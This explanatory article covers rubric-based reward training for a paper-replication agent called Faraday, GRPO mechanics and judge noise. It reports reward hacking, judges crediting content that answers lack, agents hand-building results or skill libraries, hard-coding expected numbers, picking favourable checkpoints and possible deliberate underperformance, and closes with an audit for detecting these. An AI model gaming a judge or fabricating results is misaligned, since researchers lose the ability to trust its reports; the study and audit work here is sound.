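### Rubrics as rewards

Developers already had two common ways to reward a language model in reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, which gives a verifiable reward. For open-ended questions, developers can train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. These models need many human comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

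In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini then graded 16 of the Qwen model's answers against the rubric, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

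Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge decides each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that pass, as in PaperBench. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better, and they found the fixed weights brittle. Replica's method falls between the two, since the judge marks five headings in one session and software averages the marks.

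Training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both are relative gains over training with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the 31% may partly reflect a model that had learned this judge's preferences. The 7% is more convincing because the GPQA-Diamond questions have correct answers.

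Training worked better with a separate rubric for each question than with a fixed list of generic criteria, and it helped if the rubric's writer had a good answer to work from. In one set of HealthBench runs, the model scored 23.9% after training without rubrics, 32.0% with rubrics written from the question alone, 35.9% with rubrics written from a reference answer, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. In Replica, the model that writes the rubrics has the paper but not the figure, which gives it much more information than the question alone but somewhat less than the answer would.

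### From single answers to hour-long attempts

Gunjal and colleagues trained their model on single answers and listed agents as a subject for future work. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that soon followed, DR Tulu and DeepRubric, which use rubric rewards to train agents to search the web and write reports.

Replicating a figure takes many turns, where a turn is one message from the model together with any commands in it. During one stretch of 145 training steps, with 80 rollouts per step, Faraday's rollouts contained 577,585 turns, or about 50 each. The model has to learn which of those 50 decisions were good from a single grade, and that grade varies from one grading to the next. Falck and colleagues call this kind of training prone to instability and collapse, meaning that the model's behaviour degenerates and its reward drops sharply. Much of their recipe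 is meant to prevent that.

### A small model that directs a larger one

Faraday is built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It can read, search and edit files and run commands, including one that starts Codex. Its instructions describe it as a researcher, not a coder, and tell it to leave all programming to Codex in many small requests. Codex doesn't see the task, so Faraday has to explain what it wants and how much time and computing power are available. GPT-5.5, which ran inside Codex at the end of training, has about 5 trillion parameters by one outside estimate, nearly 200 times as many as Faraday.

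A figure from the paper on peephole networks shows how this can work. The task was to train networks to produce a regular rectangular pulse. When the first attempt at training failed, Codex started to set the network's connections by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Working alone on the same figure, Codex used starting values and extra training signals to steer the network towards the desired behaviour, then picked a favourable moment to plot. Falck and colleagues took this example from the tasks on which Faraday led by the widest margins, so it is not typical.

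To keep the cost down, they used LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. Each training step used ten tasks, with eight rollouts apiece. The tasks always spanned the full range of publication years, so that no step concentrated on one period of research.

Falck and colleagues describe the reward as the mean of three independent gradings, with separate credit for each turn. But they introduced both of these only towards the end:

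| Steps | Coding model | Time per task | Gradings per rollout | Credit within a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–382 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | Equal for all turns |
| 383–489 | GPT-5.5 | 1 hour | 1 | Equal for all turns |
| 491–635 | GPT-5.5 | 1 hour | 3 | Weighted by turn |
| 636–659 | GPT-5.5 | 1 hour | 3 | Weighted by turn |

(The last stage differs from the one before it only in having corrected captions.) The full recipe therefore applied to about a quarter of the training. For the other three quarters, the model learned from one grading per rollout. We can't tell from the final scores how much each stage contributed.

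### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 for training models on mathematics. It compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need an absolute standard for a good score.

Suppose a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout *i* is

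Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here is an invented group of eight, with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.035:

| Rollout | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.57 | −0.03 | −0.85 |
| C | 0.58 | −0.02 | −0.56 |
| D | 0.59 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| E | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.62 | +0.02 | +0.56 |
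| G | 0.63 | +0.03 | +0.85 |
| H | 0.66 | +0.06 | +1.69 |

Every token that the model wrote in rollout H gets an advantage of 1.69. The algorithm makes those tokens more likely in similar circumstances and makes the tokens in rollout A less likely. Rollout E has no effect.

To stop the model from changing too much at once, GRPO limits each update. Let *x* be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The algorithm increases

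min(x × A, clip(x) × A)

where clip(x) holds *x* within a set range. Faraday's range is 0.85 to 1.35. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 35% more likely, making it more likely still brings no further gain, and the same applies to a token with a negative advantage that has become 15% less likely. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from the original Qwen.

Falck and colleagues changed the first part of the formula to compare each rollout with the average of the other seven instead of all eight, so a rollout's own score no longer affects its baseline. For H, the other seven average 0.591, so the difference is 0.069 instead of 0.060. The new difference is always 8/7 of the usual one, so the order and signs of the differences stay the same.

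Only differences within a group count, so training on eight poor attempts still reinforces the least poor one. If all eight fake their results, the most convincing fake gets the largest advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages in a group of nearly identical attempts as large as those in a group with real differences.

### What judge noise does to the reward

If the judge graded rollout F again and gave it 0.59 instead of 0.62, the group's average would fall slightly and F's advantage would change from +0.56 to −0.18. Training would then discourage the same behaviour it would have reinforced after the first grading. In their human study, Falck and colleagues disregarded differences of 0.02 or less between two attempts as within judge noise. Six of the seven neighbouring pairs in the table differ by that little.

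We can work out how much of the spread in a group is luck. Imagine grading each rollout an unlimited number of times and taking the average, which we can call its settled score. Let s² be the variance of the settled scores within the group, and σ² the variance of a single grading around the settled score. If the gradings are independent, the average of *m* of them has variance σ²/m. The scores that GRPO sees then have a total variance of s² + σ²/m, and the part due to noise is

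noise share = (σ²/m) / (s² + σ²/m)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by s² and multiplying both by *m* gives k/(m + k), where k = σ²/s² is the judge's noise-to-signal ratio. The noise share therefore depends only on *k* and the number of gradings, *m*.

Falck and colleagues measured the noise share on 16 groups of eight rollouts from steps 430 to 461, with each judge grading every rollout eight times. Averaging three gradings by the rubric judge gave about the same noise share as averaging eight by the plain-prompt judge. If the shares are equal, k/m must be equal too, so the rubric judge's noise-to-signal ratio is about 3/8 of the plain judge's. That could be because its grades of the same attempt vary less or because it separates the attempts more widely.

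The next table shows what this means if we assume that noise makes up 40% of the variance in a single grading by the rubric judge. The other figures follow from that assumption and the 3/8 ratio.

| Gradings averaged | Noise share, rubric judge | Noise share, plain-prompt judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 18% | 37% |
| 8 | 8% | 18% |

In the group of eight, a share of 40% would mean that single gradings have a standard deviation of about 0.022. If F's settled score is 0.62, one grading in eleven would give 0.59 or lower. The average of three gradings would be that low only about once in a hundred times.

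Each extra grading helps less than the one before and adds judging time. Grading 80 rollouts three times takes up to 40 hours per training step, while the rollouts themselves take up to 80 hours. Some noise in the scores is also tolerable because its effects partly cancel out over many groups. The noise mainly makes learning slower and less stable.

### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging repeated gradings does not remove a judge's bias. If a judge gives 0.05 too much to every attempt with a polished write-up, the average of a hundred gradings of such an attempt will still be 0.05 too high, and the model will learn to polish its write-ups. Only a bias that is the same for every attempt is harmless, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

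The noise share can't reveal this problem, because the settled scores come from the judge itself and any consistent bias in them counts as signal. A judge that scored attempts purely by the length of their write-ups would have a noise share of zero. The low noise of Replica's rubric judge is therefore a reason to expect steady training, but it is little evidence that the agent will get better at replicating papers.

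Training a model on a judge's score can make its answers worse. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. A panel of three stronger models graded its answers to separate test questions, and a criterion counted only if all three agreed. During training, the reward rose while the panel's scores fell.

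Fan and Yoon traced part of the gap to judges giving credit for content that the answers lacked. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge passed it. To see how common this was, they took 1,000 responses that a judge had passed and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. They found that correcting one such award can reverse the sign of an advantage in GRPO.

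Their remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. They use only the lowest score. Combined with other changes, including revising the rubrics during training, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge.

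Replica's judge is probably harder to fool in this way, because it is a stronger model than the two that Fan and Yoon trained with and can read the code instead of relying on the agent's description. But nobody has published a deletion test for it. A simple one would be to remove the peephole connections from a program that earned full marks for having them, then grade it again.

Another option is to combine the judge's score with checks that a program can run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones, and found the mixture better than either alone. For replication, a program could check whether the submitted code reruns from start to finish and reproduces the submitted figure. Passing this check would not prove the experiment sound, but an agent could not pass it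 just by writing something the judge scores highly.

### Dividing the credit among the turns

In ordinary GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent chooses a good experiment, wastes ten turns on a faulty library and still scores above the group's average, training reinforces the wasted turns as well.

From step 491, Falck and colleagues had the judge also divide the credit for each rollout among its turns. The judge gives turn *k* a weight uₖ, and software rescales the weights so that

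Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of tokens in turn *k*. The weight then multiplies the advantage of every token in that turn. Since the average weight per token is 1, this moves credit around within a rollout without making the whole update larger or smaller.

Take rollout F, with its advantage of 0.56, and suppose it had only four turns:

| Turn | Tokens | Judge's weight | Rescaled weight | Advantage per token |
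|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the experiment | 100 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.13 |
| Briefing Codex | 200 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| Studying the output | 300 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Writing the report | 400 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The judge's weights, each multiplied by the number of tokens it applies to, add up to 200. The rollout has 1,000 tokens, so the software multiplies each weight by five to make the sum equal the token count. When there are three gradings, it averages the three sets of rescaled weights, and the sum still equals the token count.

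In practice, the judge gave most credit to the early and middle parts of a rollout and to turns in which Faraday handed work to Codex. This is plausible, since a bad plan is hard to fix later. Letting the judge assign credit also gives it a second way to introduce bias, because if it overrates delegation, the agent will learn to delegate too much.

Zhu and colleagues divide the credit differently when they train research agents. Their judge keeps a list of the evidence found so far for each criterion and credits each turn only for the evidence it adds. They convert these credits into a separate advantage and add it to the whole rollout's advantage, so a useful search in a poor rollout can still end up with a positive advantage. Faraday's weights only multiply the rollout's advantage, so every turn in a below-average rollout is discouraged to some degree, including the good ones. Averaged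 over four tests of research reports, Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.7 with their method and 58.2 with ordinary GRPO.

Falck and colleagues note that Xie and colleagues also took per-turn weights from a language-model judge, but used a different formula and reported negative results.

### What happened without these parts

Falck and colleagues tested two parts of their recipe by removing them. In the first test, they continued training from a late version of Faraday, with and without the per-turn weights. The average reward rose steadily with the weights but collapsed after about 50 steps without them. Around the time of the collapse, the model's word choice became much more random and then much more repetitive.

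The computers that generate rollouts use a copy of the model that is a few steps old and normally behaves almost identically to the current one. Before the collapse, the difference between the two began to grow, eventually becoming about 100 times as large. Falck and colleagues say that this commonly precedes a collapse.

This is good evidence that the weights mattered late in training. They were not always necessary, since training gave every turn equal credit for the first 489 steps and still produced a model worth continuing from. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind, and collapses can depend on chance.

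In the second test, Falck and colleagues trained the same Qwen model from scratch without Codex, so it had to write its own code. It consistently scored lower than Faraday had at the same point in training, even with an hour per task to Faraday's 30 minutes. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps. This run used the settings from the end of Faraday's training, which should include the three gradings and the per-turn weights, so those measures evidently don't guarantee stability.

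The noise measurements are a good reason to use three gradings, but neither test varied the number, so it is unclear how much worse Faraday would have been with one.

### How much better Faraday became

Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 training tasks and 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, according to the same judge that had supplied its reward. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time, so 60% is well above chance, even allowing for some tasks coming from the same paper.

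The average gains on the held-out tasks are smaller, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues don't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If Claude averaged 60%, for example, a relative gain of 6% would be 3.6 percentage points.

The comparison with the untrained Qwen model is the clearest sign that the training worked. The untrained model had the same tools, including Codex with GPT-5.5, but was the weakest of all the agents. Putting a small model in charge of a stronger one therefore made results worse until the small model had learned how to do it.

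Faraday's lead over Claude and GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret because Faraday had more than 50,000 graded rollouts to learn what this judge rewards, and the other agents had none. The held-out tasks have new rubrics, but the same model wrote them under the same five headings as the training rubrics. GPT-5.5 also both writes Faraday's code and judges the results. If it tends to overlook its own kinds of mistake, that would help Faraday against Claude, though not against GPT-5.5 working alone.

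On the training tasks, the judge scored Faraday higher than Claude on experimental effort, support for the paper's claim and resemblance to the original figure, but about the same on integrity and on implementing the paper's method faithfully. Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday is a more rigorous scientist, and their hand-picked examples support this, but the judge's average scores suggest only that Faraday does more experiments and gets closer to the expected result.

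To test whether better instructions could produce the same improvement as Faraday's training, a control experiment had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, each using 80 new rollouts and the judge's comments. The rewritten instructions brought no meaningful improvement, which counts against the idea that Faraday merely discovered a few preferences of the judge that anyone could write down. However, the control used about 1,900 rollouts, less than 4% of the number in Faraday's training.

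According to the rewritten instructions, agents also often submit their work with 40 minutes or more left, even when told not to. Since Faraday's lead is partly in experimental effort, some of what it learned may be to keep working, which seems easier to teach by training than by instruction.

Falck and colleagues also tested whether Faraday depends on a particular coding model. They took the last version trained only with GPT-5.4 mini and ran it on the held-out tasks with GPT-5.5 instead. Its scores rose without retraining, so developers can train with a cheap coding model and switch to a better one later. But almost any agent would benefit from a better coding model, so the result doesn't show that the trained model adds as much to the stronger coding model as it did to the weaker one.

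### Independent tests and other approaches

All of these results come from Inherent. The business magazine Inc. Russia pointed out that the company evaluated Faraday with its own test, and that this test measures the replication of known work, not the ability to make discoveries. No independent evaluation of Faraday seems to have appeared yet. Falck and colleagues say they might test on PaperBench once they have trained on a wider range of tasks.

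*PAPERBENCHX* would be another candidate, since it gives credit only for what a rerun supports. The best of ten frontier agents earned 59% of the partial credit on its 93 tasks but fully reproduced only 14% of them. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, then failed to validate the results. Longer interaction did not necessarily help, so if Faraday's main advantage is persistence, it might gain less on this benchmark than on Replica.

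An agent can also learn from a judge without reinforcement learning. *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) describes RA, which replicates figures without changing its language model's weights. One component plans the work, another carries it out and a third criticises it. A separate judge then grades the result against criteria hidden from the second and third components. Another component turns the feedback into general lessons, which human experts review before RA uses them on later tasks.

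The experts can read a lesson and reject it if it would only please the judge, which nobody can do with the changes GRPO makes to a model's weights. But the rewritten instructions for GPT-5.5 were also lessons in words, and they achieved little. Expert review might explain the difference, or lessons might carry over better within one field of physics than across Replica's mixture of subjects.

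## Checking whether credit was earned by replication

A replication score is useful for testing or training only if the agent earned it by replicating the paper. The simplest check is to see which rubric criteria the credit came from.

### Where the credit came from

Starace and colleagues split their scores by the three kinds of leaf. Some of these scores appear here next to the overall replication score:

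| Attempt | Code-development | Execution | Result-match | Replication score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with BasicAgent, 12 hours | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent, 12 hours | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 with IterativeAgent, 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1 with IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts, 48 hours, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

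o1 scored 24.4% without matching any of the papers' results. The judge found code that looked right for less than half of what the rubrics required, and very little of that code worked in the clean rerun. Humans scored 41.4% and matched some results, but earned only 8.9% of the credit available for them.

We can estimate how much of each total came from code by assuming that code-development leaves carry the same share of the weight in every paper. o1 scored between 0% and 4.5% on the remaining weight, so its total of 24.4% implies that code development carries between 51% and 56%. At least nine tenths of o1's credit then came from code that looked right. The same calculation for the people puts the share of their credit that came from code between 71% and 90%. These figures are rough because the weights differ between papers, but they suggest that an agent whose code all looked right could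 score about 50% on PaperBench without running any of it.

### Does partial credit measure progress?

Starace and colleagues give credit for code and execution so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. If they had given credit only for results, the test would have been of little use in 2025, because no agent earned more than 1.4% of that credit and most earned less than 0.5%.

This defence holds fully only if an agent that earns more partial credit is also closer to reproducing the results, and o1's scores suggest that it isn't. Switching o1 from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent nearly doubled its replication score, but all of the increase was in code development. Its execution credit fell slightly, by less than the margin of error, and it still matched no results. Letting it work for 36 hours instead of 12 barely changed the total, yet the 36-hour run was the only one in which o1 matched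 any results. So partial credit helps to tell weak agents apart, but the total is a poor guide to how close an agent is to replicating a paper. The three kinds of credit could be reported separately with no extra work.

The code-only variant of the test, Code-Dev, has the same weakness. For o1, the correlation of 0.48 between the variant and the full test means that differences in one score account for about 23% of the variation in the other (0.48 squared). Starace and colleagues also fitted a line to the scores:

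full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points

Some of this link is automatic because code-development leaves make up about half of the full score. Ten more points of code credit should therefore add about five points to the full score, whether or not the code runs. The line gives 4.5, so there is no sign here that attempts with better-looking code also earned more for running experiments.

Another warning sign is that the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes in the clean rerun. Some experiments are quick once the code is written, but many of these papers involve training neural networks, and repeating that for every method and dataset would usually take hours. Most of the scripts probably crashed, ran a tiny version of the experiment or covered little of the paper. Measuring runtime doesn't require a judge, so it is a good early check.

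### Hand-built results

An agent can also get credit for output that looks right but did not come from the experiment. The crudest case is hard-coding, where a program contains the expected numbers instead of computing them. PaperBench's clean rerun and PRBench's comparison with correct answers catch some of this.

Falck and colleagues describe subtler cases, in which the program does run but the agent has built by hand something that the experiment was supposed to produce. One case involves a figure from the paper on the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of the versions. The figure shows whether the system's improvements also help with other language models, benchmarks and programming languages. Faraday ran the search and tested the best agent it found, whereas a rival skipped the search and wrote the supposedly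 discovered agent itself.

Another figure is about Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills as it explores Minecraft. The experiment measures whether those skills help with crafting tasks Voyager has not seen before. Claude's best attempt started with a library that Claude had written by hand, including skills that solved the test tasks. Faraday had its version learn the skills first.

In both cases the final measurements could be genuine, and repeating them would give the same results. To find the problem, someone has to check where the agent or the library came from. One way is to delete every saved agent, library and trained network and run the code from the beginning. If an "improved" agent exists before any search has run, the search did not produce it.

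### Simplified mechanisms and favourable checkpoints

Some attempts simplify the method until it no longer does what the paper describes. One Replica figure shows a search for promising molecules using a neural network that can turn any point in a learned space into a molecule. Codex's version could not do this, so every molecule in its figure came from the dataset. Another figure, from the paper on the materials-discovery system GNoME, shows whether a model trained on low-temperature data still works at a high temperature. Codex generated both sets of data with a single function call that had no temperature setting, so the temperature difference marked on its axis did not exist.

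Neither mistake would be obvious from the plot. A good check is to change something that ought to matter and see whether the output changes. Trying to vary the temperature in Codex's program, for example, would have shown that it had no temperature to vary. Likewise, removing the component a paper is about should remove the effect the paper reports.

An agent can also report a result from a lucky point in an experiment. Codex did this on the peephole figure with the rectangular pulse by choosing a favourable checkpoint (a saved copy of a network from one point in its training). Rerunning the experiment with several new random seeds and choosing the checkpoint by a fixed rule would show whether the result depended on that choice. In the GNoME task, Faraday did five runs for each amount of training data and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt did only one run for each amount.

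These cases all come from the tasks where the judge preferred Faraday by the widest margins. They suggest that Replica's judge can detect hand-built or simplified experiments, but they don't show how often it misses them, because an attempt whose shortcuts it missed would have scored well and so would not be on this list. All the agents were told not to fabricate results, but Faraday's instructions added that doing so would score zero. The untrained Qwen model had the same warning and did worst of all, so the warning can't explain much of Faraday's lead.

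### Write-ups, shared models and agents that hold back

The judges in both PaperBench and Replica read the agent's own account of its work, so a confident account might earn credit that the code does not deserve. This may be rarer in Replica. After studying graded attempts by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that admitting to a substitute experiment earned no credit for fidelity. It also listed faults it had found, such as supplying a program with the right answers and retuning a simulation until it agreed with the paper. One check would be to remove the write-up and have the judge grade the same attempt again. If the write-up had not earned undeserved credit, the grades for the code should barely change.

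GPT-5.5 both writes Faraday's code and grades it. Regrading by judges from other companies would help, although those judges may have some of the same blind spots.

A score can also understate an agent's ability. Starace and colleagues note that agents may have incentives to underperform on purpose, and suggest studying whether they can do so convincingly. They report no sign of deliberate underperformance, though o1 often stopped early, which lowered its score.

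### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the credit a model gains in training is undeserved. Their tasks were medical and scientific questions, not replication, but their method resembled Faraday's. It used a separate rubric for each question, a language-model judge and GRPO.

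They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI). A panel of three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers but had no influence on the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now passed and had failed 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

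exploitation rate = weight of new passes that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new passes

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

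With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. Versions of Qwen with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved the same way. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score of 29.3% at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it reached 31.6%.

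The exploitation rate is imperfect evidence. Even if a model learned nothing, some criteria would fail at one checkpoint and pass at the next by chance, and many of those passes would be undeserved. Once a model stops improving, such passes make up more of the new credit, which would raise the rate. The more convincing evidence is that the judge's reward kept rising when the panel's scores did not, and that the HealthBench score fell.

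GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement on medicine matches SimpleJudge's 83% accuracy on JudgeEval, but the material is too different for a direct comparison. A judge accurate enough to test agents may not be accurate enough to train them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved passes by what had gone wrong:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
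- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer never actually stated.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something related to the requirement but different, or merely on the same topic.

A replication judge could easily make similar mistakes. It might pass an encoder that rescales rewards correctly but uses the wrong number of bins, credit an agent with training the older network because the plot has a line for it, or accept an ordinary LSTM as one with peepholes.

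The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this reflects a general limitation of checking answers against rubrics. That may be right, but both judges are OpenAI models, and so is GPT-5.4, which wrote the descriptions that the researchers sorted.

Regrading everything with three strong models is expensive, so they also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and sampled ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the model found those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

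gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of when they did. With the weak judge, the reward kept rising until about the end of training, so it did not show when the panel's scores had peaked.

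This check would be slow to run for Faraday because it would require new hour-long rollouts with the rubric in view. It also measures how much of the rubric a model has learned, which doesn't help if the rubric is poor.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse work if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in their medical run with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions.

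On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% on avoiding faults. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations from single training runs, so they do not prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline, but the explanation is plausible.

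PaperBench's rubrics probably have the same imbalance. The published example leaves all require the agent to have written, run or recorded something, so an agent could add a misleading explanation or an irrelevant experiment without losing points on them. Replica's headings for integrity and good use of time cover faults, so its rubrics should be less one-sided. But each heading is only a fifth of the score, and nobody has compared Faraday with the original Qwen model using judges without a rubric.

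### Does judging whole attempts leave less to exploit?

The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues count against the general form of Falck and colleagues' argument that a judge is less of a fixed target than a program's check. In these experiments, too, a judge read each finished answer with a different rubric for every question, but the model still learned to exploit the weak judge. That judge kept making the same few kinds of mistake, which gave the model a fairly steady target. Exploitation was much lower with a better judge.

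Replica's judge is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and can inspect the code. This may keep exploitation low, but Falck and colleagues have not measured it.

They could test the argument with data they already have. Their first human study included Faraday's attempts from four periods of training, between steps 143 and 635. If people who had never seen the rubrics also ranked the later attempts higher, that would be good evidence that the rising reward reflected better replications.

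A second human study provides some evidence. Eleven researchers ranked sets of three attempts at the same figure, one each by Faraday, Claude and Codex, without knowing which system had made which. They produced 41 rankings across 29 tasks. The study included only sets in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers put Faraday first in 29 of the 41 rankings (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. They preferred it to Claude in 80% of rankings and to Codex in 88%.

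So people usually agree with the judge when its scores differ widely. In the first study, where many differences were small or disputed, they agreed on only 60% of pairs. But even with large differences, people disagreed with the judge in 12 of the 41 rankings, preferring at least one rival to an attempt the judge had scored higher by at least ten times what the team treats as noise. With so few rankings, the true rate of agreement could be from about 57% to 85%. GRPO also acts on differences much smaller than 0.2, where the judge is less reliable.

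The judge favoured Faraday in every case, so the study has no control group. If people had also ranked sets in which the judge put Claude or Codex well ahead, and had still preferred Faraday about 70% of the time, their preference would have been unrelated to the judge's score. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't establish whether people prefer Faraday on average, which would require a random sample of tasks.

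### When the paper is wrong

All these checks depend on the paper being right. An agent that honestly contradicted a false result would lose marks. In Replica, it could lose up to 40% of the reward, which is given for resembling the original figure and supporting its claim. Training on many papers with false results would teach an agent to produce the expected result whether or not it was real.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on claims that had failed to replicate as well as claims that had replicated. It used 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already checked for SCORE, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. Replication here means testing a claim on new data. Each team set its criteria for success in advance, normally a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty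 claims met the criteria and 19 did not.

The agent gets the paper, the claim and the new data. It plans an analysis, runs it and decides whether the claim met the criteria. GPT-4o grades the steps, and the verdict is right if it agrees with the human team's. These are the results when the agents first translated any existing analysis code into Python:

| Model | Credit for execution | Credit for interpretation | Correct verdicts |
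|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 91% | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 95% | 95% | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 82% | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 87% | 19 of 39 |

An agent that always said the claim had replicated would be right 20 times. OpenAI's o3 earned about 95% of the credit for running the analysis and for interpreting it, but got a third of the verdicts wrong. This is possible because the interpretation credit averages 13 items, so a wrong conclusion alone removes only about 8% of it.

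Getting code to run did not guarantee a correct verdict either. Translating the original code into Python often helped agents complete a run, but translation mistakes sometimes changed the numbers and so the conclusion. When GPT-5 had the data but no code, a setup closer to that of PaperBench and Replica, its plans improved but its verdicts agreed less often with the human teams'. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that tests of execution alone may overestimate how useful an agent is. But the test is small, and GPT-5 leads o3 by only four claims. The human verdicts may also be wrong, because a true effect can fail to show up in a new sample.

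Machine learning has no comparable collection of failed claims for testing agents. Building one would be difficult, because a poor replication can make a true claim look false. For example, one Replica figure tests whether an automated paper reviewer becomes more accurate when it reflects on its own reviews. Codex replaced five rounds of reflection with a single prompt for criticism, and the reviewer's accuracy barely changed, so anyone who trusted that attempt would have doubted the paper.

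Some of the variants that Claude Opus 4.8 made from Replica's figures could serve as a rough substitute. In ten, it changed the paper's claim, usually by reversing it, and rewrote the text and figure to match. One rewritten paper claims that the Adam training method doesn't need a correction step that in fact makes it more stable. If the original finding is sound, a careful experiment over the same settings should contradict the rewritten paper. Reading the agents' attempts would show whether they reported the contradiction or looked for settings that hid it.

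### An audit, step by step

The checks described above work best when those that take the least effort come first, so that the more demanding ones have fewer attempts to cover. The first five steps examine a single attempt, and the rest examine the judge.

1. Split the score by kind of criterion. If nearly all the credit is for code that looks right, treat the attempt as unfinished code and stop there.
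2. Run the code on a fresh machine, without any saved results, trained networks or libraries of the agent's own making. Compare the running time with the size of the experiment that the agent says it ran.
3. Trace every number in the final table or figure to the computation that produced it. Give no credit for numbers that have no such source.
4. Change the random seed, then remove the component that the paper is about. The result should survive the first change, and the effect should shrink or vanish after the second.
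5. Search the log for runs and checkpoints that the agent tried but did not report, and check whether the write-up mentions them.
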